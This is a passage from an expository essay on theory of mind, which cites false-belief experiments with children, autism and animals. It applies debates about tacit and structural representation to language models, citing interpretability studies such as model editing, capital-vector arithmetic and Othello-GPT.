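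Leslie found support in the candy-box task, in which the box turns out to hold a pencil. In an experiment by Perner, Leekam and Wimmer, most three-year-olds could say what they had wrongly thought was inside, yet nearly half of them said that a friend would expect a pencil. Leslie took this to mean that they could represent a false belief but could not work out who would have one. *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task* (Zaitchik-Samet, 1989) describes contrary evidence from Gopnik and Astington's version of the task, in which children of this age claimed that they had thought all along that the box held a pencil.

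Perner did not accept that pretending shows metarepresentation. A pretender needs to keep a real and a make-believe situation in mind and act out the make-believe one. The make-believe situation is not a claim about the real one, so it can't be mistaken. A mother who pretends a banana is a phone doesn't falsely believe that it is one. On Perner's account, then, a child can follow her game without any idea that a mind represents the world, and the game gives no practice with the hard part of understanding Sally's false belief. Lillard (2001), in *Pretend Play as Twin Earth*, explains that the opposing claim is a strong one because it requires children to consider mental representations during play and understand them as mental representations.

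Part of the disagreement is about what "metarepresentation" means. For Leslie, it is enough to represent an agent, an attitude such as pretending, and a quoted content. Perner also requires an understanding that the content can be true or false. A system that represents pretending could therefore meet Leslie's condition without meeting Perner's. The two conditions differ less when the attitude is belief, because a system that uses BELIEVES properly must predict that Sally will act as if the quoted content were true and so fail to find her marble.

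Leslie's account predicted that children who rarely pretend would have trouble with false beliefs, because it held that one mechanism supports both pretending and belief attribution. Perner's account left this open. Autistic children rarely engage in pretend play, so Leslie, Baron-Cohen and Frith gave them the Sally–Anne test. About 85% of the typically developing children passed, as did 86% of the children with Down's syndrome, whose average IQ was 64. Of the autistic children, whose average IQ was 82, 80% failed. This supports a link between pretending and attributing beliefs, though some other difficulty could have caused both problems.

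### Photographs that go out of date

Photographs should give young children as much trouble as beliefs if their difficulty is with representations in general, but should be easy if their difficulty is with minds. Zaitchik (1990) tested this in *When representations conflict with reality*, using what became known as the false-photograph task. In one puppet show, Bert takes a Polaroid of a toy duck on a bed, and Ernie then puts the duck back in the bathtub. The child sees only the back of the photograph and answers the question, "In the picture, where is Rubber Duckie?" The task has the same structure as Sally's story, with a photograph in place of a belief.

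Photographs were no easier than beliefs. Of the three-, four- and five-year-olds in the first experiment, only the five-year-olds did better than chance with photographs. In a second experiment, 26 four-year-olds answered 94% of the questions about beliefs correctly but only 72% of those about photographs, although all of them could say where the toy had been when the puppet took the picture. Zaitchik concluded that young children have a general problem with representations, and Perner's supporters welcomed the result.

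In a study published in 1992, Alan Leslie and Laila Thaiss found the opposite pattern in autistic children, most of whom answered correctly about photographs and wrongly about beliefs. Together with the results from the four-year-olds who did better on beliefs, this shows that a child can pass either task while failing the other, so no single ability can explain success on both.

To answer the question about the duck, a child must decouple "the duck is on the bed" from the fact that it is in the bathtub. If a single device did all such decoupling and autism impaired it, autistic children would fail both tasks. They passed the photograph task, so their difficulty must be narrower. Leslie locates it in a mechanism specialised for understanding agents, the "theory of mind mechanism" (ToMM). A photograph has content but no agent or attitude, so children can reason about it without ToMM.

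Perner and colleagues explained the difference in another way. The photograph correctly shows where the duck was when Bert pressed the button, so it is out of date but not false. Sally's belief is about where the marble is now, and it is false. Passing the photograph task therefore doesn't require understanding misrepresentation.

Their experiments gave them three reasons to separate the tasks:

- Success on one task barely predicted success on the other. Of 66 children, 37 passed the belief task and 33 the photograph task. If the two were unrelated, 18 or 19 children should have passed both, and 21 did.
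- Making children look at the back of the photograph while they answered raised their success from 35% to 67%. Making them look at the doll who held the false belief raised it only from 28% to 33%. Perner and colleagues concluded that children often misunderstand which scene the photograph question is about, the one in the picture or the one in front of them.
- When the experimenters asked "In Mary's head, what is on Peter's shirt?", 8% of answers were right, against 53% for "What does Mary think is on Peter's shirt?" Children evidently don't think of beliefs as pictures inside people.

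They also cite work by Parkin on signposts. A sign that points to the wrong place for an object is false, though it has no mind. Young children said that the sign showed the object where it really was, and success with such signs correlated strongly with success on false-belief tasks. This supports Perner's explanation for typically developing children. For autism, the decisive test would be whether autistic children who pass with photographs also pass with misleading signs. Leslie's account of the deficit predicts that they would, while Perner's gives no reason to expect it.

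The same comparison would be useful for machines. A system that answers correctly about an outdated photograph has shown that it can distinguish a past scene from the present one. Misleading signs are a stricter control because, like Sally's belief, they are false. A system that handles both signs and beliefs may represent misrepresentation in general, so the experimenter still has to find out whether it distinguishes what a sign shows from what a person believes.

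### Factive theory of mind

Both accounts treat false belief as the central case. Phillips and Norby argue in *Factive Theory of Mind* that this emphasis was a mistake. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff claimed that chimpanzees have a theory of mind because they could pick out the solution to another agent's problem. Several philosophers objected that a chimpanzee could do this just by knowing which solutions work. They suggested testing whether chimpanzees attribute false beliefs, since that knowledge would not be enough to pass such a test. Phillips and Norby accept the objection but think there are other ways to meet it.

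Phillips and Norby start from the difference between factive and non-factive verbs. "Know", "see" and "realise" are factive, meaning that nobody can know or see what isn't so, while "believe", "guess" and "imagine" are not. Much of everyday mindreading concerns factive states, as when we consider whether a colleague has heard the news or a friend knows about the surprise party. They propose that theory of mind has two essential parts, tracking and separation. Tracking is keeping up with how another agent understands the world. Separation is keeping that record apart from one's own view, so that one uses the record to predict the other agent and one's own view to decide what to do.

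They compare the two records to maps. Let M_S be the set of things the onlooker takes to be true, and M_O the set of things the onlooker represents the other agent as taking to be true.

- Without a theory of mind, M_O is always identical to M_S.
- With a factive theory of mind, M_O can leave out things that are in M_S, but it can't contradict them.
- With a non-factive theory of mind, M_O can contain something that M_S says is false.

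A factive mindreader can also represent someone as knowing more than it does. If you know that a friend hid a banana while you were out, you don't know where to put it on the friend's map. Phillips and Norby suggest that you keep a set of possible maps, with the banana behind the door in one and in a box in another, and so are not surprised wherever the friend finds it. Separation also rules out a simpler method, in which an animal has one map and notes whether another agent is aware of the situation. If you saw someone put a banana in one box but missed the banana that went into another, such an animal must treat you as knowing about both bananas or neither, so it can't predict that you will go to the first box.

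Their example of a factive mindreader is the rhesus macaque. Laurie Santos and colleagues offered monkeys on an island off Puerto Rico two boxes that each held a grape. Both lids had bells, but the experimenters had removed the ringers from one set. When a person sat with their head down and could not see the boxes, 12 of 14 monkeys tried to steal from the silent box. When the person was watching, 11 of 16 went to the noisy one. The monkeys apparently took account of what the person would notice, but they have not shown that they understand false beliefs.

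Phillips and Norby propose the diverse-knowledge task to test for these two abilities alone. The subject can see into two rooms, each with two boxes, while another agent can see into Room 2 only. An experimenter hides a banana in one box in each room. A subject that tracks the agent's knowledge should expect the agent to go to the correct box in Room 2, and should have no expectation about Room 1. A subject that keeps the agent's map separate should go straight to the correct box itself in both rooms, and no single map could produce both patterns. As with any such task, experimenters must still exclude the possibility that the subject is using simple rules about behaviour that give the same answers.

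A factive mindreader would fail the Sally–Anne test, because it could represent Sally as not knowing where the marble is but could not predict where she would look. It might still appear to pass if it also assumed that ignorant people look in the wrong place, because the story has only one wrong place, the basket. Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs* reports that Fabricius tested young children on a version of the task with a third, empty box. When asked where a boy would look for the chocolate bar he had left in the blue box, children chose the blue box half the time and the empty red one half the time. If that result is general, some children who pass the two-box task are reasoning about ignorance.

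### The metarepresentationalists' reply

Leslie's and Perner's writings on this subject predate factive theory of mind, but they contain answers to it. Leslie separated PRETEND and BELIEVE, whose contents need quotation marks, from SEE and KNOW, whose contents do not. To represent someone as seeing the king of France, an onlooker must accept that there is one. So an animal that represents only seeing and knowing never has to handle a content it rejects, and its success at this is not evidence of metarepresentation. Leslie also expected autistic children to do well on tasks about what other people can see, and cited a study in which they did.

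Phillips and Norby object that it is too strict to require an understanding of falsehood. They argue that psychologists credit infants with representing number without requiring them to understand negative numbers, and so should not require an understanding of false beliefs either. Perner gives the good answer that negative numbers are an addition to counting, whereas a representation by its nature can be wrong. An animal whose second map omits facts but never contains false ones could treat that map as a list of the facts that bear on what the other agent will do, without understanding that the agent takes the world to be some way.

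Another disagreement is about what false belief adds. Phillips and Norby think it adds nothing specific to minds. It requires the ability to represent a state of affairs that conflicts with what one takes to be true, which people also use to reason about what would have happened if things had gone differently. They point out that young children who fail false-belief tasks also fail simple tasks that require this kind of reasoning. Leslie can reply by citing the autistic children who passed the photograph task but failed the belief task. These children could apparently reason about what other people see and about content that conflicts with the present scene, but still could not attribute a false belief. This reply is weaker if Perner is right about photographs, since an outdated picture doesn't conflict with anything the child believes about the past. Phillips and Norby also cite evidence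 that autistic people find reasoning about alternatives to fact difficult.

The order in which children acquire these abilities does not settle the question either. Some psychologists think that young children treat the mind as a container for copies of whatever is in front of it, which would let them understand knowledge and ignorance but not error. Zaitchik-Samet asked the ten youngest children in one experiment, all under three years and eight months, whether Cookie Monster knew where the cookies were after Big Bird had secretly moved them. They answered correctly 35% of the time, compared with 20% when asked where he thought the cookies were. With so few children, this shows little except that they found the question about ignorance difficult too.

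Phillips and Norby explicitly allow that an animal can have a theory of mind without representing beliefs at all. Their claim is therefore compatible with Leslie's and Perner's accounts of belief, and the dispute is over whether mindreading without beliefs deserves the name "theory of mind". The accounts would ask different things of a child, an animal or a computer program:

- **Leslie:** The system has a structured state that identifies an agent, an attitude, an object and a content. It can reason with the content without treating it as fact, and it uses the attitude to predict what the agent will really do.
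- **Perner:** The system treats the content as the agent's claim about the actual situation, and can represent that claim as false. It should therefore cope with misleading signs as well as with mistaken people.
- **Phillips and Norby, for theory of mind:** The system keeps a record of what the agent understands, updates it separately from its own view, and uses it to predict the agent. The record may do no more than leave out facts that the agent has missed.
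- **Phillips and Norby, for false belief:** The separate record can also contradict the system's own view.

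## The view that tacit representation is enough

Leslie's format gives an attributed belief its own state, with separate places for the agent, the attitude and the content. But minds and machines also act on information that none of their states explicitly represents. A pocket calculator's answers obey the laws of arithmetic because of how engineers arranged its circuits, and no part of it contains a statement of those laws. Several philosophers have argued that much human knowledge is tacit in this way. If a theory of mind can also be tacit, a system might answer correctly about Sally without having any state that stands for her belief. Representationalists have to decide whether that would count as attributing the belief to her.

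### Explicit, implicit and tacit

Dennett defined information as explicit if the relevant place in the system contains a physically structured object, such as a formula, that has an interpretation and that the system can read. A sentence in a language agent's text file about what Sally believes is explicit in this sense.

Information is implicit if it follows from what is explicit. Suppose a system has stored that Sally saw the marble go into the basket, that she was outside when Anne moved it, and that people expect things to be where they last saw them. Sally's belief that the marble is still in the basket is implicit in these three sentences until the system infers it. People have countless implicit attributions. Most would agree that their neighbour believes elephants are heavier than teacups, though they have never thought about it.

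Information is tacit if it affects what the system does through the system's causal organisation, as in the calculator. Implicit information, by contrast, has no effect until the system derives it.

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued in 1990 that explicitness mainly concerns how quickly a system can get at information and use it, and that printed words misleadingly suggest explicit information must be something one can point to. A system might keep a log of where everyone was at every moment. The log contains enough information to work out what Sally thinks, but the system would have to search it and reason about what it found, so on Kirsh's view her belief is not very explicit there. According to Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005), the philosophers Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin went further, holding that easy access and varied use are enough, so even knowledge spread across a network's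 connections can be explicit.

Steiner objects that information a system could use is different from information it is using now. He proposes that a content is explicit at a given time if there is a distinct physical structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying that content. The structure doesn't need a grammar or its own region of the brain. Two patterns of active neurons can share some neurons but not all of them, because then nothing would determine which content the pattern carried. This definition suits neural networks better than Dennett's because it allows overlapping patterns but excludes a network's weights, where the same numbers store many contents at once.

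Psychologists use "implicit" in another sense. *Knowledge, explicit vs implicit* (Kirsh, 2009) notes that they apply it to knowledge that people cannot put into words or bring to consciousness. Some infants look towards the place where a mistaken person will search, long before they can answer a question about it, and developmental psychologists call this implicit false-belief understanding. Other researchers have had trouble replicating several of these results. Even if they hold up, the label describes the child's access to the information, not its form. An infant might have a distinct state for the person's belief that guides the eyes but not speech. Likewise, a language model that writes "Sally thinks it's in the basket" has put the belief into words, but this doesn't establish what kind of state produced those words.

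### The chess program and its queen

Dennett's best-known example of a content with no corresponding state is a remark by the designer of a chess program, who said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually expect to chase that queen around the board. But Dennett pointed out that nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early".

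Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asks what could make the remark true. One dull possibility is that the program has a general rule to bring out its highest-rated piece in certain positions. When those positions come up early, the program constructs the goal of moving its queen, and this goal is explicit while the program runs. Cummins sets that case aside and describes several ways in which a system can have information that it never represents:

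- **The order of steps can carry it.** A program that diagnoses faulty circuits might check the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, its state carries the information that the power supply is fine, though its memory contains no record of this. A chess program might consider its queen only when no other piece has a good move. If its scoring rewards aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, it will turn to the queen too soon.
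- **The environment can carry part of it.** Directions made up only of turns and landmarks can lead a visitor to Cummins's house, but nobody could work out its location from the directions alone. Similarly, a program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents might respond in ways that force its queen out.
- **The program can execute a rule without representing it.** A chess program might contain the instruction to deploy the queen early. The computer's interpreter, the software that runs the program, reads that instruction, but the chess system itself just acts on it. Cummins compares this to a rubber band, which stretches when someone pulls it without representing any rule about stretching.

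In all of these cases, according to Cummins, the program lacks the belief that it should move its queen early. It does represent the current position of the pieces, and it can use that representation as a premise in its reasoning. If it can learn, it can also check the representation against evidence. Cummins takes these to be the main necessary conditions for belief. Information that the program does not represent in this way still helps to explain what it does, and he thinks cognitive scientists neglect it.

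Similar cases arise in false-belief tests. If a system passes by always naming the object's starting place, the information about what characters believe lies partly in the habits of the people who write the stories, as the location of the house lies partly in the streets. Another system might check whether the character left the room and, if so, run a routine that names the earlier place. Whenever the routine runs, the system's state carries the information that the character may be mistaken. But if the system can't use that information for anything else, such as predicting that the character will be surprised, it has not represented a mistaken belief under Cummins's conditions.

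### Fodor's reply

Fodor could accept the chess example because his requirement was narrower than Dennett's criticism suggested. He applied his motto, "No intentional causation without explicit representation", to what he called core cases, in which a thought that someone has at a particular time causes something. The program's moves come from its explicit representations of the board and of possible moves, not from an event of thinking that the queen should come out. The early queen is a side effect of how the program processes those representations.

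Fodor also had a reason to leave some rules tacit. If a system had to consult a written rule before every step, it would need another written rule for applying the first, and so on forever. At some point the system must be built to do the right thing without consulting a rule. He could therefore leave an onlooker's rules about belief tacit while requiring a symbol for Sally's belief.

Steiner thinks Fodor's motto is too strong. A neural network's weights store a great deal of background knowledge that no symbol expresses, and this knowledge affects how one pattern of activity leads to the next. But he doubts that there could be intentional causation without at least one explicit representation, so he and Fodor disagree mainly about what else can have contents and causal effects.

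Dennett saw a different gap in Fodor's position. His *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988) points out that Fodor sets out to defend beliefs and desires but ends up arguing for states that have contents and causal powers. Someone could accept such states and still deny that they are enough like beliefs to vindicate everyday psychology. Dennett adds that Fodor's arguments for a language of thought are independent of the book's main argument. So some internal causes may have contents without being sentences, and accounts of tacit knowledge try to describe them.

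### Ten names and ten predicates

The philosopher Gareth Evans asked what it would take for someone to know a theory tacitly. His question came from a dispute in which the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language, and the philosopher W. V. Quine objected that many different sets of rules fit the same behaviour. Quine's objection raises the question of what makes one set the right one if the speaker has none of them written down.

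Evans answered with a toy language of 100 sentences, each joining one of ten names to one of ten predicates. One theory of the language has a separate rule for the meaning of each sentence. Another has ten rules for the names (for example, "a" refers to Harry), ten for the predicates ("F" is true of bald things) and a rule that a sentence is true if its predicate is true of whatever its name refers to. These 21 rules give the sentences the same meanings as the first theory's 100.

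A speaker's use of the 100 sentences fits both theories equally well. Evans proposed that knowing one of them tacitly means having a separate disposition for each expression to which the theory gives its own rule. He understood each disposition as a real causal state of the speaker, so the two theories predict different effects of damage and learning. If damage removes one state from a speaker who tacitly knows the list, that speaker can no longer understand one sentence. If it removes the state for "a" from a speaker who tacitly knows the smaller theory, that speaker can no longer understand any of the ten sentences about Harry. A speaker with the smaller theory who learns one new name can understand ten new sentences at once.

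Neither Evans nor Martin Davies, who developed the idea, applied this example to belief attribution, so the version here is invented. It has ten characters and ten places where a marble could be. Any character might think the marble is in any of the places, which makes 100 possible attributions. Two systems correctly predict where each character will look. One has a separate mechanism for every pairing of a character with a place. The other has ten mechanisms for the characters, ten for the places and one that links a character to a place.

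| Event | 100 separate mechanisms | 21 shared mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism fails | The system loses one attribution | It loses ten if the mechanism was for a character or a place, and all 100 if it was the link |
| An eleventh character appears | It needs ten new mechanisms | It needs one |
| Someone moves the basket to another room | It must change ten mechanisms | It must change one |

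Nobody could distinguish these systems by their answers, but an experimenter could easily do so by interfering with their parts. Goodale and Mascarenhas draw a similar contrast between a table and a grammar. Evans's contribution is to ask about one system's causes rather than a whole population of minds, as they did.

### Davies's constraints

Davies placed tacit knowledge of a rule between explicit knowledge of it and mere conformity to it. Conformity is cheap. A network that tells cats from dogs conforms to a rule about pointed and floppy ears, but if every cat in its pictures also has slit pupils, it conforms equally well to a rule about pupils. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets out the three constraints that Davies proposed for tacit knowledge, using the example of a network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin":

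1. Semantic description: the network's inputs and outputs have meanings. Here the inputs are about landmarks and the outputs name cities.
2. Causal systematicity: where inputs and outputs follow a common pattern, one component of the network is responsible for all of them. Davies called this component a causal common factor. A single component should lead from every sentence about the Eiffel Tower to "Paris", and another from every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate to "Berlin".
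3. Syntactic structure: inputs of the same kind share a physical property that engages the right component. Davies used "syntactic" for the physical properties that determine an input's effects, which need not have anything to do with grammar.

The tacit view relies mainly on causal systematicity, which also provides a reply to Quine's objection. A network that has memorised each sentence separately may complete all of them correctly, but changing one of its internal connections will alter only one answer. If a network's answers about the Eiffel Tower all depend on a common factor, changing that factor will alter every one of them.

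Davies thought that networks with distributed representations, in which each item is a pattern over many units, fail the constraint of syntactic structure. In such a network, "coffee" produces one pattern in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee". The patterns have no single property in common, so nothing guarantees that they engage the same component. Without that guarantee, Davies saw no causal systematicity. Likewise, if a network's pattern for Sally's belief changes with every rewording of the story, the network may have a different process for each wording and no general grasp of what she believes.

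### Budding's case for language models

Budding accepts the first two constraints and weakens the third. In her version, inputs with similar meanings don't have to share an identical property, as long as the network maps them to nearby regions of its vector space. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors. She argues that this mapping sorts inputs by meaning and steers similar ones towards the same processing.

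Her objection about "coffee" is in one way weaker against transformers than she suggests. The first layer of a transformer gives a token the same vector wherever it occurs, apart from information about position in some designs, and context changes that vector only in later layers. So every use of "coffee" starts from something common. Paraphrases are harder because they may share no words, so the proposal has to rely on how close their vectors are. But close vectors don't guarantee common processing. "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" and "Sally thinks the marble is in the box" should have similar vectors, since they differ by a single word, yet they must lead to different predictions. Common processing depends on which differences later layers respond to, so most of the evidence has to come from experiments that interfere with the network.

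Budding's thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?*, assesses two methods that rely on interventions and finds preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge for at least one of them. She draws on Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), who studied how GPT-J, an early language model, stores facts. They disrupted the network's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers. When they edited the weights there to link the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the new location also appeared in answers to paraphrases of the original prompt, while answers about unrelated things mostly stayed the same. Budding concludes that the edited part works as a causal common factor and that this is good, though preliminary, evidence of tacit knowledge.

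Budding acknowledges several weaknesses in this evidence. The edits sometimes failed to carry over to paraphrases and sometimes changed unrelated answers, perhaps because the same units take part in many processes. Peter Hase and colleagues also found that editing other layers worked about as well as editing the layers the first method had picked out. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the network normally stores the fact where the edit was made, and a common factor may extend over several layers.

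Budding also uses "tacit" in two senses. In the first, knowledge is tacit if an observer needs special tools and interpretation to find it. In the second, it is tacit only if nobody could, even in principle, say what the relevant structure means. A grammatical rule that researchers find in a network with such tools is tacit in the first sense and explicit in the second. Almost everything in a language model is tacit in the first sense, including a state whose only function is to stand for Sally's belief, so how hard a state is to find is a poor guide to whether the system has it.

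### Weights and activations

The Eiffel Tower experiments concern a fact that the model learned in training and keeps in its weights, not anyone's belief. What a character believes in a newly invented story can't be stored there. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues that researchers should distinguish the contents stored in a network's weights from the contents of the activation vectors that pass through it, and should expect a network to have more than one kind of representation.

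The debate about tacit representation tends to conflate two pieces of knowledge involved in attributing beliefs. One is the general theory of belief, for example that people who miss a change go on believing what they believed before. The other is the particular attribution, for example that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket. The general theory may be tacit in a neural network's weights, with no sentence expressing it, while the attribution is explicit in the activations, where a distinct pattern represents it.

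Cummins's chess program follows its rules without representing them, but it represents the board explicitly. One of its tacit rules has it update that representation whenever the opponent moves. A language model's weights could likewise lead the network, as it reads that Sally has left and Anne has moved the marble, to keep the old location linked to Sally. Even Fodor could accept such a model if the resulting pattern of activation had the structure he requires.

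The division isn't perfect, because a network can also store attributions in its weights. A language model trained on texts about the history of astronomy may have stored the fact that Ptolemy believed the Sun goes round the Earth. It may also have stored the answer to the Sally–Anne story, which is widely known. Such attributions resemble a fact that a person remembers without thinking about it for days. When a question draws on one, the network may form an active state for the belief, or its weights may produce the right word without such a state. A researcher who wants to study how a model attributes beliefs should therefore use new characters and events.

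### Could the attribution itself be tacit?

If a network answers "basket" when Sally doesn't see the marble being moved and "box" when she does, some activations must differ between the two stories. Even a wholly tacit attribution would therefore involve differences in the activations, but none of those activations would have the function of representing Sally's belief.

A network might read that Sally left and that Anne moved the marble, and then use a separate route through its layers for each prediction about Sally. One route leads to the prediction that she will look in the basket, another to what she would tell a friend, and a third to her surprise at finding the basket empty. All three predictions are right, but no state connects them. If an experimenter damaged the first route, the network would mispredict where Sally will look but still correctly predict what she would tell her friend.

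Fodor and Leslie would deny that this network attributes a belief, because it has no state with the required content. Cummins would agree, because nothing in the network could serve as a premise in new reasoning. Evans would too, judging by his contrast between tacit knowledge and belief. A person who believes that a substance is poisonous can avoid it, give it to an enemy or take a little to get out of an obligation, while a rat that has learned to avoid it simply avoids it. Evans concluded that a belief can serve many different projects but a state of tacit knowledge can't. Budding notes this difference and leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge in any stronger sense.

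Clark and Clapin have the most permissive standard of explicitness, but the network would have trouble meeting even theirs. They require that a system be able to use the information in various ways, and each of these routes can be used to answer only one question. To answer a new question, such as whether Sally would accuse Anne of taking the marble, the network would need another route.

Suppose that one component helps produce all of these answers, including the new one. This is a causal common factor in Davies's sense. It varies with what Sally believes, and later processing uses it to predict what she will do, say and feel, so it meets the information condition and the use condition. It is also explicit by Steiner's definition, though perhaps not by Fodor's, since it may have no separate parts for Sally and the basket. The more a network's answers about Sally depend on a common cause,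 the less reason there is to call the attribution tacit. If the answers have no common cause, the people most likely to say that the network attributes a belief are those, like Schwitzgebel and Dennett, who don't require an inner representation.

It is harder to say where a system represents the attitude than where it represents the content. In Fodor's picture, a sentence in a person's mind counts as a belief because of how the mind uses it, and nothing labels it as a belief. A network might treat Sally's belief in the same way. An active state would link her to the basket, and the weights would use that link as a belief. Leslie would object that this state leaves out the attitude, but the second map in Phillips and Norby's account has no label for the attitude either. If the network also reads stories about what Sally hopes or pretends, the weights alone can't supply the attitude, because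 the same link between her and the basket would have to lead to different predictions. Its activations must also carry information about which attitude the story describes.

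## The view that content comes from shared structure

Suppose one state inside a network helps produce all its answers about Sally. A theory of content still has to explain why that state is about Sally and the basket. Structural theories explain this by comparing the mind to a map. Distances on a good street map mirror distances in the city, and people find their way because of that match. On a structural theory, internal states represent things because relations among the states mirror relations among the things, and because the system relies on the match.

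### Why a match is not enough

A structural correspondence pairs internal states with things in the world so that a relation among the states holds exactly when a matching relation holds among the things. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines it this way:

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are vehicles, f(v) is the thing that f assigns to vehicle v, V is a relation among vehicles, and H is a relation among things.

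Suppose three units in a network have activations of 2, 5 and 9, and a basket, a box and a cupboard stand in a row from left to right. If we pair the units with the objects in that order, one unit is less active than another exactly when its object stands to the left of the other's. The activations therefore share the row's structure, although activation is not a position in space.

The same activations also match three people in order of height, or three kings in order of reign. Choosing in advance which unit goes with which container doesn't solve the problem. If 5 is paired with the basket, 9 with the box and 2 with the cupboard, "is less active than" no longer matches the row, but the relation that holds only from 5 to 9, from 5 to 2 and from 9 to 2 does. Three things form nine ordered pairs, counting each thing with itself, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible relations among them. Whichever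 of these holds among the containers, exactly one of the 512 relations among the units matches it, so a correspondence requires only enough units.

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that perception tells us only about the structure of the physical world. If that were so, Newman argued, we would know little about the world except how many things it contains. In Shea's example, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded to the towns, mountains and rivers of India before the colonial survey mapped the country. The surveyors made a map on which the matching relation, distance between marks, is one that people can see and use.

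### Maps that a system uses

Most structural theorists therefore require the system to exploit the correspondence. For Shea, this means that processing must respond systematically to the relation among the vehicles, that the relation in the world must matter to what the system does, and that the match must help explain why the system succeeds. (What counts as success for a system is a matter for theories of function.)

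Vervet monkeys' alarm calls, one each for eagles, leopards and snakes, fail this test. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are higher than snakes, so some relation among the calls mirrors "higher than". But a monkey that hears the eagle call responds without comparing it with the others, so the relation among the calls doesn't represent anything, even though the calls carry information about predators.

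Shea's main positive example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Each cell fires when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. The cells' arrangement in the brain doesn't follow the layout of the places, but cells for nearby places come to activate one another as the rat explores. When the rat is resting or about to set off, cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes. Shea supposes that the rat runs through several sequences leading to a place where it has found food, and follows the shortest. If so, the rat uses the timing of its cells' firing as a stand-in for distance, and it finds short routes because the timing matches the distances.

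On this view, a new cell could represent a place without ever having fired there. Its links to the other cells would be enough to determine which place it represents, just as an unlabelled dot on a map represents a particular spot because of its distances from the labelled ones.

Elisabeth Camp pointed out that place cells might work more simply, with the brain only keeping a list of pairs of places between which the rat has moved. In a reply to reviewers of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea agreed that each entry would then be like a little sentence, that the list would not be a structural representation, and that much of the evidence fits Camp's proposal. He also conceded that researchers had not yet shown conclusively that place-cell sequences guide navigation. Artiga (2026) doubts more generally whether structural representation is a useful notion, arguing that on any interpretation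 it may be unable to do the theoretical work expected of it.

### Countries and capitals in a language model

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this approach to language models. Researchers have found many correspondences inside them. For example, words for similar colours produce somewhat similar activations. To find out whether a model exploits such a match, Williams asks two things:

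- **Causal sensitivity:** does later processing respond to the relation among the internal states?
- **Success relevance:** does the model's success depend on how well that relation matches the one outside?

If the neurons in a brain differed slightly in color, the pattern of colors might happen to match the structure of something in the world. The colors would still represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them.

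Williams's main evidence of causal sensitivity comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick's *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023). They gave GPT2-Medium, a small early language model, an example question about the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. At each layer, they converted the model's running vector into a next-word prediction. The top prediction was at first "Poland", then changed to "Warsaw" after one layer added a vector.

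Merullo and colleagues extracted that vector and tested it in prompts unrelated to capitals. In a nonsense pattern such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", the model would normally continue with "China". When the vector replaced what several late layers would have added, the model produced "Beijing". Across countries, the right capital rose on average from about tenth to about third among the candidates, and it came first 21.3% of the time. In about 37% of cases the vector had no real effect. They think some failures came from the model's weak associations for rarely mentioned countries and from the way it splits names into tokens. Sometimes the vector produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

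The results show that adding one vector can carry out roughly the same step for many countries. Williams also suggests that the model computes the offset from "France" to "Paris" and applies it to "Poland". The relation between two vectors would then itself affect the output, as causal sensitivity requires. He calls this extension speculative, and the experiment did not test it.

Success relevance is harder to establish. Distances among activation patterns in a frog's brain might by chance mirror distances among asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responded to the distances among its activation patterns, the asteroids would not explain how it catches flies. For a language model, what explains success depends on its task. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, few people hear the news and nobody retrains the model. Answering "Warsaw" now fails if the model's task is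 to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict the next word, because most people would still write "Warsaw". Williams determines a model's task from its training.

### Matching the words or matching the world

A model's vectors might mirror only the statistics of text. "Poland" often occurs with "Warsaw", and "France" with "Paris", and the model could rely on that pattern alone. Its vectors would then match the real relation between countries and capitals only because the patterns in the text do. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that counts of how often words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of geography. Finding such a model in a network's activations therefore doesn't show that the network learned anything beyond the counts.

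Williams proposes separating the two readings with cases in which word statistics and facts diverge. Text probably links Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with its capital, Abuja. An experimenter could shift a layer's activations to better fit either the facts or the word statistics, and see which change helps the model more. If the model has only been trained to predict text, a change helps when it makes the model produce likelier words. Even then, shifting toward the facts might help more, since a model imitating a writer who is bad at geography might first work out the true capital and then adjust the answer. If developers have also trained the model on human ratings, the experimenter should count accurate answers instead.

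Chen and colleagues (2023) came close to this in an experiment that shifted two models' activations towards or away from the coordinates of a city named in the prompt. Shifting them away made the models much less accurate about which country the city is in, while shifting them towards the right coordinates helped only slightly. Williams notes that the team did not compare these shifts with ones that fit word statistics. The team also scored the answers for truth, although the models had been trained only to predict text.

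### The network that learned Othello

The best-known evidence that a transformer can exploit a match with something outside it comes from the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the list of squares played, not the board, the disc colours or the rules.

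On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Another version was trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, to test whether the model had memorised games. Its error rate was only 0.02%.

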